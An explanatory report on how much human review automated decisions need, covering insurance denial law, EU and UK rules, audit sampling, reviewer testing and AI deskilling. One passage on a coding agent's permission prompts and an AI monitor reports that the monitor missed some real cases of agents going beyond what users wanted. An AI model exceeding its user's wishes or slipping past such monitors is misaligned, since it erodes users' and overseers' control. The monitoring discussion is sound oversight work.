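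The statute doesn't mention AI. An earlier draft of the bill banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, but legislators dropped that wording. The Arizona Medical Association, which introduced the bill, nevertheless describes it in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) as prohibiting insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker on denials. That fairly describes the law's effect on medical-necessity denials. An insurer may still let an AI recommend a denial, and may let it approve claims without human review.

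Arizona bans the automatic "no" described earlier but still allows the automatic "yes". The referral rate therefore equals the share of claims the AI would deny on medical grounds. If the AI would deny 8% of claims, a medical director reviews that 8%, however confident the AI is. This review can catch wrongful denials but not wrongful payments, which makes sense if going without treatment harms a patient more than paying for an unnecessary scan harms an insurer.

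The statute's main weakness may be that it sets no minimum time per review. The law determines which cases need review and the insurer decides how many reviewers to employ, so only the time per case can adjust to the workload. Suppose an insurer's AI proposes 1,000 denials a day and each takes 5 minutes to review properly. If each doctor reviews for 6 hours a day, the insurer needs 14 doctors. Two doctors could keep up only by spending 43 seconds on each case.

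In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a large American insurer, that compared claims with lists of approved combinations of tests and diagnoses. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 5 minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Even so, the figures show how software can in effect make nearly all the decisions that doctors formally make.

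Arizona's requirement of independent judgement seems to rule out that practice, but an inspector would need records to prove a breach. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that a separate change to state law ended the requirement for the medical director to sign the written denial of a prior authorisation. Insurers must still keep internal records of which director was responsible, but a name doesn't show whether that director read the file. An insurer would have much better evidence if it also logged the time spent, the documents opened and the share of proposed denials overturned.

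### European and British duties without a rate

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more general and requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risk and autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

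Neither article gives a general referral rate, a time per case or a required level of reviewer accuracy. The one exception is that when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The referral rate for matches is therefore 100%, although the Act allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

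The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Under British data protection law, if nobody had "meaningful" involvement in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the AI's recommendation, and should weigh it against all the available information rather than apply it routinely.

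This test applies to each decision, so a lender that has staff check 10% of its automated refusals afterwards has not involved a person in the other 90%. The law does not require the lender to refer those refusals in advance, but applicants can ask for a review, so the review rate depends partly on how many do. If 2% of 5,000 refused applicants ask, staff get 100 cases, but these may not be the ones the AI most likely got wrong. People who don't know they can object, or don't suspect a mistake, get no review.

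### AI agents that ask before they act

Referral rates can also depend on an AI product's settings, which determine which actions need approval. For example, a coding agent may stop and ask its user, who acts as the reviewer, before it changes a file or runs a command.

Users approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of them. This figure alone does not show whether the users are careful. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful:

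| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 10 | 60 | 93% |
| Refuses 7% at random | about 1 | about 69 | 93% |

If users approve most requests, most requests only delay the agent. The value of asking depends on the rest. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is for a harmful action, the user notices half of these, and each request takes 10 seconds to answer. Preventing one harmful action then takes 2,000 requests, or about five and a half hours of the user's time. That time is worth spending if the action would have deleted a company's customer database, but not if it would have misnamed a file. Someone who has just approved hundreds of harmless requests may also notice fewer than half of the harmful ones.

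Anthropic has reduced the number of permission requests in several ways. One is a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections, within which it can act freely. This cut requests by 84% in the company's internal use, according to *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The auto mode introduced in 2026 goes further by having a second AI model judge the agent's actions in place of the user. This model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It is unclear whether users would have stopped more or fewer of the 52, because their 93% approval rate covers mostly harmless requests.

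In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is reasonable for edits that the user can reverse, but it doesn't help with an email that has already been sent, so a product should still ask before taking actions that nobody can undo.

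### Fixed rules or risk-based rates

The best argument for a fixed rule is that the operator may not bear the consequences of its errors. Suppose a wrongful denial does a patient harm equivalent to the cost of 60 reviews, but costs the insurer only as much as 5, mainly for handling appeals. In the 10,000-case example, reviewing even the low-confidence group is worthwhile only if the loss from an error is at least the cost of about 7 reviews. An insurer that counted only its own costs would therefore review nothing, while one that also counted the harm to patients would review both the low- and medium-confidence groups. A mandate protects patients without requiring the regulator to examine the insurer's cost estimates or trust its AI's confidence scores.

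Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. It is much easier for an inspector to check that each denial has a named medical director than to check that a threshold reflects the actual consequences of errors. A patient who wants to contest a decision also benefits if a particular person had to consider the case and can explain the outcome. That benefit is weaker if the person was named but did not review the case. Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries a physician's name, but in the later stages the AI sends it out before any physician has seen it.

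However, a fixed rule can send reviewers many cases where they add nothing. In the same example, reviewers made the results worse when they also reviewed the high-confidence cases. A legislature cannot easily adjust such a rule when the AI improves or the reviewers turn out to be worse than expected.

Another weakness of basing rollout stages on a number of cases is that the clean cases provide evidence only about the version of the AI that handled them. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned in a commentary on the Doctronic pilot that vendors may make significant changes to a tool after adoption without the same scrutiny. A rule that sent the AI back to an earlier stage after each major update would address this but would require more reviews.

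Many operators could combine the two approaches. A fixed rule suits irreversible decisions and decisions that seriously harm someone outside the organisation, provided the operator must also show that reviewers have enough time and sometimes overturn the AI. For other cases, the operator can set the rate based on measured accuracy, the consequences of errors and review capacity. Utah's pilots already work partly this way. Hard stops send certain patients to a physician regardless of the AI's confidence, while the amount of review for everyone else depends on the AI's record.

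## Auditing the decisions that no one reviews

An AI's accuracy becomes hard to measure once people stop reviewing its confident decisions. The reviewer's decision on a referred case gives some indication of whether the AI would have been right, but a mistake in a case the AI decides alone may never be discovered.

Suppose the AI in the 10,000-case example refers the low- and medium-confidence groups and decides the other 7,000 cases itself. It is right on 98% of those, so it makes 140 mistakes a day. If its accuracy on them fell to 95%, it would make 350, but reviewers would still receive the same 3,000 cases and their results would not change.

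This is the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles the diagnosis. Cases with known answers are not a random subset, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on the rest. In the example, the AI is right on 77% of the cases that people review and 98% of those they don't, so the reviewed cases understate its accuracy. The error can also go the other way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may be too high where it matters most.

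### Retraining on the reviewed cases

Retraining can make the blind spot worse. If an AI confidently approves a new kind of fraud, no reviewer labels those purchases as fraud, so the next version has no examples of it to learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which training only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one complete data would produce.

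Pinterest met this problem with a model that screens posts for low quality. Posts with low scores pass automatically, and people review the rest. In *PinSieve*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ways of retraining the model on past data. They measured the share of the next month's low-quality posts that would escape review if the lower-scoring half of that month's posts passed automatically. After retraining on a representative random sample, the share was 15.6%. After retraining that concentrated on the model's known mistakes, it was 71.9%, which is worse than the share of about 50% that random scores would have missed.

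Over the monthly tests, the model's average miss rate was 21.7% without retraining. Retraining on random samples lowered it to 17.7%, and retraining on a mixture of representative, uncertain and recent posts lowered it to 13.3%. The mixture needed roughly the same share of low-quality posts and spread of scores as normal traffic. To estimate these miss rates, Pinterest needed labels for posts that had passed automatically, and it got them mainly by auditing a sample of those posts.

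### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample gives every automated decision a known chance of being checked. The operator can run one in five steps:

1. Set the chance of selection for each kind of case, and choose the cases at random.
2. Send them to reviewers without the AI's answer, ideally mixed with referred cases so that nobody knows which are audits.
3. Record each case's chance of selection along with the reviewer's decision.
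4. Weight each result by 1 / (chance of selection), so that a case with a 1-in-50 chance counts for 50 cases.
5. Calculate the error rate and its margin of error.

Programmes can audit human decisions in the same way. An eye-screening programme in Bangladesh, described in *Trends in Diabetic Retinopathy, Visual Acuity, and Treatment Outcomes*, automatically sent 10% of the photographs that its human graders had marked normal to a second grader. The later stages of Utah's prescribing pilots also rely on checking a sample.

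If every case is equally likely to be audited, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of audits. The last column below uses the 3 / *n* rule from the discussion of Utah.

| Audited cases | Margin of error if 2% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.3% |
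| 3,000 | 0.5 points | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | 0.25 points | 0.025% |

Measuring a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point therefore takes about 3,000 audits. At 100 a day, they take a month and use 7% of the capacity of the 20-person team described earlier. Large changes show up sooner. If the error rate jumped from 2% to 5%, a week's 700 audits would find about 35 mistakes instead of 14. A rise to 3% would usually take about two weeks to detect.

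### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

An operator can get the same precision from fewer audits if mistakes cluster just above the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 automated decisions each day are close to the threshold, and 120 of the 140 mistakes are among them. The table shows a month in which the operator audits 700 of the decisions close to the threshold and 700 of the others.

| | Close to the threshold | Well above it |
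|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | 30,000 | 180,000 |
| Mistakes among them | 3,600 | 600 |
| Audits | 700 | 700 |
| Mistakes the audits would find | about 84 | 2 or 3 |
| Decisions each audit stands for | 43 | 257 |

These 1,400 audits measure the overall error rate about as precisely as 3,000 drawn evenly would. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 6% instead of 2%.

The operator shouldn't cut the sample of very confident cases much further. The estimate for that group is based on only two or three mistakes, and the group may contain the errors that the referral rule is least able to catch, like the unsafe household tasks that Sonnet got wrong every time in the tests by Shi and colleagues. If such cases had no chance of being sampled, weighting couldn't correct for their absence.

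### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors' mistakes can easily outnumber the AI's. In the example, reviewers are wrong on 5% of high-confidence cases and the AI on 2%. If the questions are yes-or-no and the auditor and the AI make mistakes independently, the auditor would disagree with the AI in 204 of 3,000 audits, but the AI would be wrong in only 57 of those. An operator who treated every disagreement as an AI error would report an AI error rate of 6.8%.

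If *d* is the rate of disagreement and *e* the auditors' error rate, the corrected estimate is:

AI's error rate = (*d* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

Here that gives an estimate of (6.8% − 5%) / 0.9, or 2%. But the margin of error doubles to about 1 percentage point, and the estimate is very sensitive to *e*. With the same disagreements, it would be 3.0% if the operator assumed that auditors were wrong on 4% of cases, and 0.9% if the operator assumed 6%.

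Rechecking the disagreements usually works better, as with the errors in expert labels discussed earlier. Here senior reviewers would decide 204 cases again, without knowing which answer came from the AI.

### Changes in the incoming cases

Audits take days or weeks to reveal a change, but the operator can see the referral rate immediately, without knowing the correct answers. In the example, the rate is normally 30%. With 10,000 cases a day, chance would rarely move it by more than a percentage point, so a jump to 33% would suggest that either the cases or the way the AI scores them had changed. To find out which, the operator can run a fixed set of old cases through the AI again. If their scores have moved, the AI has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated it.

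A steady referral rate is weak evidence of safety. If the AI's accuracy on cases it is confident about falls from 98% to 95% but its confidence does not change, the referral rate stays at 30%. A rise in difficult cases of one type can also cancel out a fall in another, and a daily quota keeps the number of referrals constant.

A change in the referral threshold can look like a change in the AI's accuracy. If the AI refers only the low-confidence group, it would have been right on 60% of the cases that reviewers see. Adding the medium group raises this to 77%, though the AI has not improved. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes more generally that hidden labels can create an apparent shift in the data. An operator should therefore compare periods using weighted audits of all automated decisions, not results from the review queue.

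The audits can also show whether the AI's confidence is still calibrated. In this invented example, the overall number of mistakes is exactly what the stated confidence implies:

| AI's confidence | Audits | Mistakes expected from its confidence | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–97% | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| 97–99% | 1,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Over 99% | 1,500 | 8 | 25 |
| All | 3,000 | 48 | 48 |

Only the breakdown by confidence shows that the AI is wrong three times as often as it should be when it is most confident. Raising the threshold to 99% would refer 1,500 of these cases to human reviewers, but none of the 25 confident mistakes.

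Small subgroups also need attention, because a random audit includes few of their cases. A group that makes up 1% of cases will supply about 30 of 3,000 audits drawn at random from all cases. If the AI were wrong on 10% of that group, the audit would find about three mistakes, and the overall error rate would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. An operator can audit a larger share of such groups and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. But among 20 subgroups, about one will look abnormal by chance at the usual 95% level, so the operator should check any warning against a fresh sample before changing the system.

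### Using audits to move the threshold

Operators can use audits to adjust the threshold as well as to measure errors. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a rule under which a person reviews every case below the threshold and a small random share of those above it. The operator sets a limit on the share of the AI's mistakes that go unreviewed. In the example, that share is 17% (140 of 840 mistakes).

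In the simplest version, the threshold moves only when a person finds an AI mistake. A mistake found below the threshold lowers it slightly, because the system is catching errors. The threshold rises much more when a random check finds a mistake above it, because that mistake represents others that nobody checked. With a limit of 10% and random checks on 5% of confident cases, one mistake found above the threshold raises it by more than 170 mistakes found below would lower it.

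Gibbs and colleagues proved that the expected share of mistakes that escape review approaches the limit as mistakes accumulate, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated or the cases keep changing. The guarantee applies over the long run, so the share can still exceed the limit in some weeks. The guarantee is also weak if mistakes are rare, and it assumes that reviewers are always right.

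They also worked out how much the missing labels slow learning. Even if the mix of cases never changes, no method can be guaranteed to shrink the gap to the best possible policy faster than in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of decisions. Halving the gap can therefore take eight times as many decisions, whereas halving an ordinary margin of error takes four times as many observations.

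### Learning from sparse corrections with CARE

Reviewers' corrections could also improve the AI itself, but a threshold set for the old version may not suit the new one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, designed a method called CARE (calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation) to update both from the same human answers. It works on yes-or-no questions:

1. A statistical model learns how human answers differ from the AI's and applies each correction to similar cases. If the AI misjudges a pedestrian at one junction, the correction also affects its predictions at similar junctions.
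2. CARE tests the corrected predictions on reviewed cases that it left out when fitting them. It weights these cases to allow for how the system selected them.
3. It uses the results to set a threshold for each new case, and refers the case if the corrected confidence is too low.
4. A separate rule can refer extra cases that would be especially useful for learning.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, at any given time, the probability of a wrong final decision stays within a limit the operator chooses. The proof assumes that human answers are always right and that cases arrive independently from an unchanging population. It therefore covers changes in the AI but not changes in the incoming cases.

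The table compares CARE with a method that calibrates a threshold on the AI's original confidence and does not correct its predictions. Both had a 5% error limit, and the referral rates include cases used for set-up.

| Task | Referred, threshold only | Referred, CARE | Final error rate, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting near-collisions in driving | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| Spotting workplace hazards in videos | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.8% |
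| Deciding whether a robot should act | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.8% |

Across all the tasks, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the comparison methods. On the driving task, it referred 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases and 25.6% of the last 1,000, while the error rate of its own predictions fell from 13.1% to 8.6%.

The error limit did not always hold exactly. In tests with eight hate-speech detectors, final error rates ranged from 3.7% to 5.3%. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases, not each subgroup. In the driving test, the threshold-only method's error rate exceeded 5% in two of six groups. Both groups contained cases where the original AI predicted no collision.

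These experiments used benchmark labels in place of human reviewers, except in the driving test, which used a more detailed simulation. If a reviewer had been wrong on 10% of the referred driving cases, the error rate would have risen by 2.7 percentage points to about 7%. The experiments also used the same rule to protect decisions and to choose cases for learning, so they did not test separate checks on confident cases. An operator who adopts CARE would still need a random audit to find out whether the incoming cases had changed.

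### Waiting for outcomes

Later outcomes can reveal mistakes that auditors would miss. Radiologists had missed 82 of the 223 cancers that the AI would have cleared at the looser threshold studied by Bernstein and colleagues, and those 82 were found only through follow-up. A random sample of 3,000 of the roughly 85,000 cleared mammograms would include about eight cancers. Radiologists rereading the sample might recognise five, which is too few to detect anything but a large change.

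Follow-up covers every woman whose records are complete, but it takes at least a year. PRAIM avoided this delay by having radiologists still read every mammogram, which saves far less work than leaving some unread.

A merchant gets no such follow-up on the purchases it declines. Leitão and colleagues note that the merchant can still compare two systems that decline the same share of purchases, since the better one will let through less fraud. To estimate how many good customers it turns away, the merchant could approve a small random share of the purchases it would normally decline and accept some losses from fraud.

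### Monitoring a skin-cancer AI in the NHS

DERM, an AI made by the company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of suspicious marks on the skin. If it labels a mark benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for the company, describe how two hospitals monitored DERM in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. A dermatologist audited every case that the AI would have discharged, but knew what the AI had recommended.

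| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI would discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the dermatologist overturned | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Skin cancers found among those | 12 | 0 |

If every overturned discharge counted as an AI mistake, the error rate would be about 40%. Counting only confirmed cancers gives 0.8% for version A and zero for version B, though the plausible range for version B extends to about 0.2%. These are minimum figures, because patients whom both the AI and the dermatologist cleared had no biopsy. In a later *Response* to critics, the researchers partly accepted that patients who dropped out before a final diagnosis could bias their results.

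Thomas and colleagues recommend a monitoring scheme based on this experience:

- Before launch, the company and the hospital agree what counts as a right answer (laboratory results, in the case of cancer) and how they will share the data.
- A second reader checks the AI's discharges until it has met its targets for at least six months at two or more sites.
- Staff search for patients who return with the same mark, as a delayed check on discharges.
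- Specialists investigate every missed cancer. For DERM, this was a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert.
- The company reports performance every quarter and keeps a register of problems, with limits that trigger an investigation.

Routine audits also found that staff had taken a few photographs with an unapproved lens, a problem that would probably not have shown up in the overall error rate.

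The data on darker skin were too sparse to show whether the AI was safe for those patients. Only 94 marks on patients with the two darkest of six skin types had a final diagnosis, and these included one basal cell carcinoma and one very early cancer. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, reports in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* that patients with black or brown skin will get an additional human review while hospitals gather more evidence.

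Researchers disagree about when hospitals can stop using a second reader. Thomas and colleagues concluded that their results justified removing the check for low-risk cases. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, think this may be premature. At a hospital department in North West England, dermatologists reviewed 311 of the AI's assessments, and four marks it had called benign turned out to be cancers (1.3%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.4% to 3.3%). In guidance quoted in Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, NHS England suggests that hospitals consider starting with a second reader and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence".

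A hospital that stops checking every discharge could check a random 10% instead. It could still estimate the AI's error rate with a tenth of the work, but it would catch only about a tenth of the cancers that a full second reading would find.

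## Tracking the reviewers and knowing when to change the rate

Reviewers, like the AI, can get worse, and an operator may not notice because usually nobody checks their decisions on referred cases. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, call such unnoticed declines "silent quality regressions". An operator can look for them with seeded cases and blind second reviews. Agreement between reviewers, time per case and the rate at which reviewers overturn the AI take less effort to collect but are harder to interpret.

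### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known answer that the operator places in the review queue without telling the reviewer. The reviewer decides it as usual, and the system records whether the decision was right but does not act on the decision. Past referrals whose right answer has since become certain are a good source, because easier cases would overstate *h*, the reviewers' accuracy on referred cases. The set needs both "yes" and "no" answers, because a reviewer who always says "yes" would get a perfect score on a set of only "yes" cases.

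Suppose the 20 reviewers in the 10,000-case example are normally right on 75% of low-confidence cases, and the operator wants to know if this falls to 70%. The number of seeded cases needed is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / 0.05]² ≈ 480

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of tests when accuracy has not changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 70%. In practice, the operator investigates if reviewers get fewer than about 345 of the 480 right. At 24 seeded cases a day, the test takes 20 working days and about two hours of the team's time each day. Larger falls show up sooner:

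| Fall in accuracy | Seeded cases needed | Whole team, 24 a day | One reviewer, 1.2 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 70% | 480 | 20 working days | 400 working days |
| 75% to 65% | 125 | 5 working days | 104 working days |
| 75% to 60% | 56 | 2–3 working days | 47 working days |

At this rate, seeded cases can reveal a decline in the team's accuracy but not a small decline in one reviewer's. The figures also hold only if the operator knows the normal accuracy precisely. Comparing one period with another takes about 1,000 cases in each.

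An operator who waits for all 480 results will be slow to discover a large fall in reviewer accuracy. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart can reveal it sooner because the operator updates a running total after every seeded case. To look for a fall from 75% to 70%, the operator adds 2.6 points for each wrong answer and subtracts 1 for each right one, never letting the total go below zero. At 75% accuracy, the total tends to stay near zero. It rises by about 0.1 points per case at 70% and by more than 0.4 at 60%, so it reaches the alarm level much sooner after a large fall.

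### Projected bombs and hidden test questions

The idea is older than modern AI. Broadbent noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make industrial inspectors and people monitoring radar more efficient (quoted in Schwaninger and Wales, *One year later*). Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projected image.

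The best evidence that this works comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the screeners' scores with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past them. Screeners who detected more projected images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing.

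Screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected images, so the scores overstated their performance. A screener who scores 90% would probably find fewer than 90% of real threats, but the scores are still useful for comparing screeners and tracking changes over time.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many images it takes to compare individual screeners reliably. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. They cite a minimum reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 where a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

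| Reliability | Images per screener, first half-year | Images per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers rose because most screeners' scores moved towards the maximum, which left smaller differences to measure. A reviewer who gets 1.2 seeded cases a day would need 130 to 270 working days to reach the figures for 0.8, so a manager should be slow to discipline anyone based on a month's results.

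The main objection to seeded cases is that reviewers learn to spot them. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. Each of the two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. If reviewers recognise seeded cases and take extra care over them, their scores can stay high while their work on real cases gets worse.

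Content moderators face similar tests. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety staff, calls the method "reverse quality sampling". It warns that seeded cases must look exactly like regular ones, which is hard when moderators normally check a user's history or when an old post describes a danger that has since passed.

Companies that pay people to label data also hide test questions in the work. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, an account by the medical AI company Qure.ai, describes batches of 30 audio recordings, three of which have known answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers recognise and flag test questions when a small pool of them is reused. A simple defence, described in Appen's *Quality Management*, is to stop giving workers tasks once they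 have seen every test question. But workers can also share the answers, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) mentions.

In the running example, each reviewer sees about 300 seeded cases a year, so a library of 300 would last a year without repeats. The operator should retire cases that nearly everyone gets right and add new ones regularly. Pinterest uses a model to find posts unlike those already in its expert-labelled test set, and experts then label those posts. This keeps the set from missing new kinds of content.

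Seeded cases can also show when reviewers make mistakes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners in which projected images revealed that performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Second reviews and agreement

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides a random share of referred cases without seeing the first decision. These are real, current cases, so nobody can recognise them as tests. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior reviewer settles the case.

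Agreement between reviewers is less sensitive than accuracy to a decline in their performance. If two reviewers are each right on 75% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. If both fall to 70%, they agree on 58%. Detecting this change with the same settings as before takes about 725 double reviews, compared with 480 seeded cases. If 60 cases a day get a second review, this takes 12 working days. Each day requires five hours of extra reviewing, plus time to settle about 22 disagreements.

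Because reviewers can share mistakes, their agreement can stay high while accuracy falls. Tian and colleagues therefore measure agreement and correctness separately. They take low agreement as a sign of an ambiguous policy or poor training, and high agreement with low correctness as a sign of a shared misunderstanding, which calls for retraining on that point.

For rare findings, raw agreement is misleading. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 of 100 cases and both flag the same 2. They agree on 94 cases, but only because 92 of them are ones that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

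kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Second reviews and seeded cases work best together. If reviewers are right on 85% of seeded cases but only 75% of the real cases that senior reviewers have checked, the seeded cases are probably too easy to judge or to recognise as seeded. If accuracy on seeded cases stays level but second reviews find more mistakes, the incoming cases have probably changed.

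### What overturn rates and review times can show

The overturn rate is the share of referred cases on which the reviewer's decision differs from the AI's answer. A low rate, like the high approval rate for Claude Code, may reflect a good AI or inattentive reviewers. In this invented example, reviewers see the AI's answer on 1,000 referred cases:

| | Good AI, careful reviewers | Poor AI, inattentive reviewers |
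|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes | 50 | 400 |
| Mistakes the reviewers correct | 40 | 45 |
| Right answers the reviewers spoil | 10 | 5 |
| Overturn rate | 5% | 5% |
| Mistakes left | 20 | 360 |

Seeded cases where the AI displays a wrong answer would quickly distinguish the careful reviewers from the inattentive ones. The careful reviewers correct 80% of such mistakes and the inattentive ones 11%, so 20 cases would usually be enough.

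A high overturn rate is also ambiguous. In the low-confidence group of the running example, a third of the overturns would replace a right answer with a wrong one if errors are independent. When reviewers do not see the AI's answer, inattentive reviewers who guess "yes" or "no" disagree with it about half the time, which raises the overturn rate where the AI is mostly right.

Reviewers may also have a personal reason to agree with the AI. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that an expert who overrules an AI and is wrong has to defend the decision, so agreeing can feel safer. An operator who wants honest corrections should have overturns checked before treating them as errors.

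A low overturn rate also does not show that a review is unnecessary. The Business Times opinion piece *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* argues that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if reviewers seldom intervene, but that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls. The article also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent.

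Time per case can reveal reviews too short for anyone to have read the file. Smaller changes in time need to be checked against accuracy on seeded cases. If reviewers speed up and their accuracy holds, they have probably gained experience, but if it falls, they are probably rushing.

### Losing skill when the AI takes over

Reviewers may lose skill if an AI does part of their work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared the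 three months before the AI's introduction with the three months after.

| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

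The study does not establish that the AI caused the fall in detection. In the Science Media Centre Spain article, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Budzyń and colleagues trace the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test this explanation. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose skill within three months. Detection with the AI on was also lower than before its introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, so something other than the AI may have lowered detection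 whether it was on or off.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task, and that this shift is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, three of the study's authors called their work hypothesis-generating.

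Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for other factors, that final rate was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

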